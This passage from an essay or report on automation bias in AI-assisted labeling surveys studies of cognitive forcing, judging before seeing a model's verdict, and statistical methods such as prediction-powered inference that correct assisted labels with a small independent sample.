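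Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything could have scored well. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a better design for testing checks on AI-written scientific code. The test mixed 65 planted defects with 69 harmless changes, and a language model read the reasons for each rejection. One reviewer in the pipeline rejected 46 of the defects, 44 of them because of the planted fault. The harmless changes were an imperfect comparison because most of the objections to them concerned real weaknesses.

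Planting too many errors can make reviewers seem more careful than they normally are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Spending 27 minutes to check a whole draft is then worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of drafts contain an error. When 30 percent of drafts had an error but the instructions gave the rate as 3 percent, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but they may respond similarly. A labeler who sees planted errors all day would learn to expect them and check more than usual.

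Measuring deference as well as the catch rate requires having people judge the same items without the advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI system's marks and once without. In some scans, the system had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as normal without the marks and only 23 percent with them. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent. This suggests experience protects people from false alarms, but with so few readers at each level, one or two of them could account for much of the difference.

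### Judging before seeing the advice

If labelers record an answer before the model's verdict appears, the team can see which answers they changed after seeing it. The team also gets an independent label for every item, not just for a sample. Douglas County's screening teams worked in this order.

Recording an answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" steps, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system named the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice. The table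 shows the percentage who chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

When the advice was wrong, the forcing steps recovered less than half of the performance people lost. They made almost no difference to performance overall, which implies that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the advice was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three steps, so the study doesn't show that deciding before seeing the advice works better than waiting for it.

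Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the forcing steps. It quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate them but most other users to abandon such systems. An employer can require paid labelers to answer before seeing the AI's verdict, but labelers who resent the step may enter anything to get past it.

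Experts who judge first may barely use the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's findings from the start, and eight had to record their own before seeing the system's. Final answers matched the system's 91 percent of the time in the first group and 89 percent in the second. Most of those matches were on findings that were plainly absent. When the system flagged a finding as present, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed 71 percent of the time, and those who judged first agreed 65 percent of the time.

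On findings that radiologists rarely dispute, those who judged first were right more often than the other group when the system was wrong (66 percent compared with 62) and less often when it was right (94 percent compared with 96). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Judging first took no extra time, and both groups spent a little over three minutes per image. But the radiologists who judged first found the advice less useful, and they changed their minds in only about 5 percent of the cases where the system disagreed with them. The system was more accurate than they were, so they probably rejected some good advice. This is less of a problem in an audit, where the auditor needs their first answer, than when the goal is the best diagnosis.

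Other results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite their earlier experiment with non-experts, in which the order made no detectable difference. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found that forcing steps worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites evidence that under time pressure, advice given before the first decision may balance speed and accuracy better than advice given afterward.

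The question reviewers are asked seems to affect how much they over-rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step in the plan changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions was no improvement and may have done harm.

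Withholding part of an explanation can also make people think, but a full explanation may work better. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with people finding the shortest path through a network or correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it more. This seems to conflict with the fact-checking experiment, where reasoning shown with a verdict misled people. A likely reason for the difference is that people can quickly check an explanation of a short path or a spelling mistake.

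### Correcting many assisted labels with a few independent ones

A team may not be able to collect independent labels for every item. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives an example with 100 labels from people, which yield an unbiased but imprecise estimate, and 5,000 from an automatic rater, which yield a precise but possibly biased one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed how to combine the two in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They designed the method for machine predictions, but a team can use assisted human labels instead, provided that labelers produce them in the same way throughout.

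In an invented example, a team wants to know what share of a model's answers are accurate:

1. Labelers who can see a second model's verdicts label 20,000 answers and mark 92 percent of them as accurate.
2. The team draws another 1,000 answers at random from the same source. For each one, it gets a label from someone who sees the verdict and another from someone who doesn't.
3. The assisted labelers mark 910 of these answers as accurate, and the unexposed labelers mark 840. The assisted labels are therefore 7 points higher.
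4. The team subtracts 7 from 92 and estimates that 85 percent of the answers are accurate.

In general:

estimate = average of the many assisted labels + average of (unexposed label − assisted label) in the sample

The 1,000 unexposed labels alone would have given an estimate of 84 percent with a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the assisted and unexposed labels differ on 80 of the 1,000 answers, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The team would need around 1,700 unexposed labels to match that precision without the assisted ones. The combined estimate is more precise because the small sample only has to measure the difference between the two kinds of label, which varies less from answer to answer than the labels themselves.

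If the assisted labels are poor, this estimate can be less precise than one from the unexposed labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a number, λ, that sets how much the assisted labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for an average:

estimate = λ × average of the many assisted labels + average of (unexposed label − λ × assisted label) in the sample

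When λ is 0, the formula does not use the assisted labels, and when λ is 1, it is the same as before. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased because the second term removes, on average, any bias the first term adds. The team can choose the λ that gives the smallest error.

The unexposed sample doesn't have to give every item an equal chance of selection. The method in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) sends people more of the items on which a language model reports low confidence, then corrects for the uneven selection. If a team checks the result after every batch and stops once the number looks good, an ordinary confidence interval will be wrong more often than it should be. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid however often the team checks.

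All these methods treat the unexposed labels as correct. If people working alone accept too many false statements, the estimate moves toward their mistaken figure, so money for experts and extra time is best spent on the small sample.

The correction also applies only to averages. In the example, the team learns that assisted labelers accept about 7 points too many answers, but not which of the 20,000 labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on them will still learn from the mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can also estimate regression coefficients, which could show that the labels are most inflated for, say, answers with references. The team could then have people relabel those answers.

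An average is often enough for an audit. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, labels contaminated by AI suggestions raised a model's F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some themes. A few hundred labels made without seeing those suggestions would have revealed an error that large.

### Evidence, practice and accountability for agreeing

The fact-checking experiment described earlier suggested that showing people quotations without a verdict is the safest kind of help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result from a question-answering task, where listing the model's sources made people rely less on its wrong answers and feel more confident in their own. But a model that picks the quotations can still mislead people by leaving one out, so labelers also need to be able to do their own searches.

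Practicing without the tool improves the judgment people rely on when the tool is wrong. Over Jain and colleagues' series of experiments, the accuracy of people working alone rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. Practice probably explains much of this gain, although the researchers did not randomly assign it and some weaker participants may have dropped out. A team could have new labelers work alone for their first few weeks, then return to unaided work regularly. The items with hidden verdicts could provide this practice without adding to the workload.

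Disagreeing should take no more work than agreeing. At Allegheny's hotline and in one version of the emissions experiment, only disagreeing took extra work. A team could ask for the same evidence in both cases, such as the sentence from the source that supports the label, and have supervisors review a random sample of agreements along with the overrides. None of these studies tested applying the same requirements to agreement and disagreement, so the case for it is indirect. Asking for evidence would slow down every label, and labelers could just paste in the first passage they find.

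### When people are weaker than the model

The strongest objection to collecting independent judgments is that unaided people may be too inaccurate to be worth asking. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the model was far more accurate than people working alone. Withholding the model's help from such people produces worse labels.

They also make poor auditors. Suppose a model's verdicts are right on 950 of 1,000 items, and a labeler working alone is right 70 percent of the time. The labeler will disagree with 35 of the 50 wrong verdicts, but also with 285 of the right ones. Somebody then has to sort through 320 disagreements, of which only about one in nine points to a real error. With a labeler who is right 95 percent of the time, about half of the disagreements would be real errors. In principle, a team that knows the first labeler's accuracy can use the 320 disagreements to calculate the model's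 error rate of 5 percent. But if the team believes that accuracy is 69 percent instead of 70, it will get an error rate of 2.6 percent.

Independent labelers are therefore of little use without skill, but they can have help. An audit needs people who haven't seen the verdicts being audited, and they can be experts with plenty of time, a search engine and original sources. Help from another model is riskier, because different models increasingly make the same mistakes.

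The loss in accuracy is also small if only a sample of the labels has to be independent. If help raises labelers' accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, hiding the help on one item in twenty lowers the accuracy of the whole set by a quarter of a percentage point.

On some tasks, even experts with time and sources can't tell whether a model is right, so nobody can supply the independent labels. A team could still take a program or proof known to be correct, insert an error and see whether reviewers notice. But reviewers who catch inserted errors might miss the mistakes the model makes on its own.
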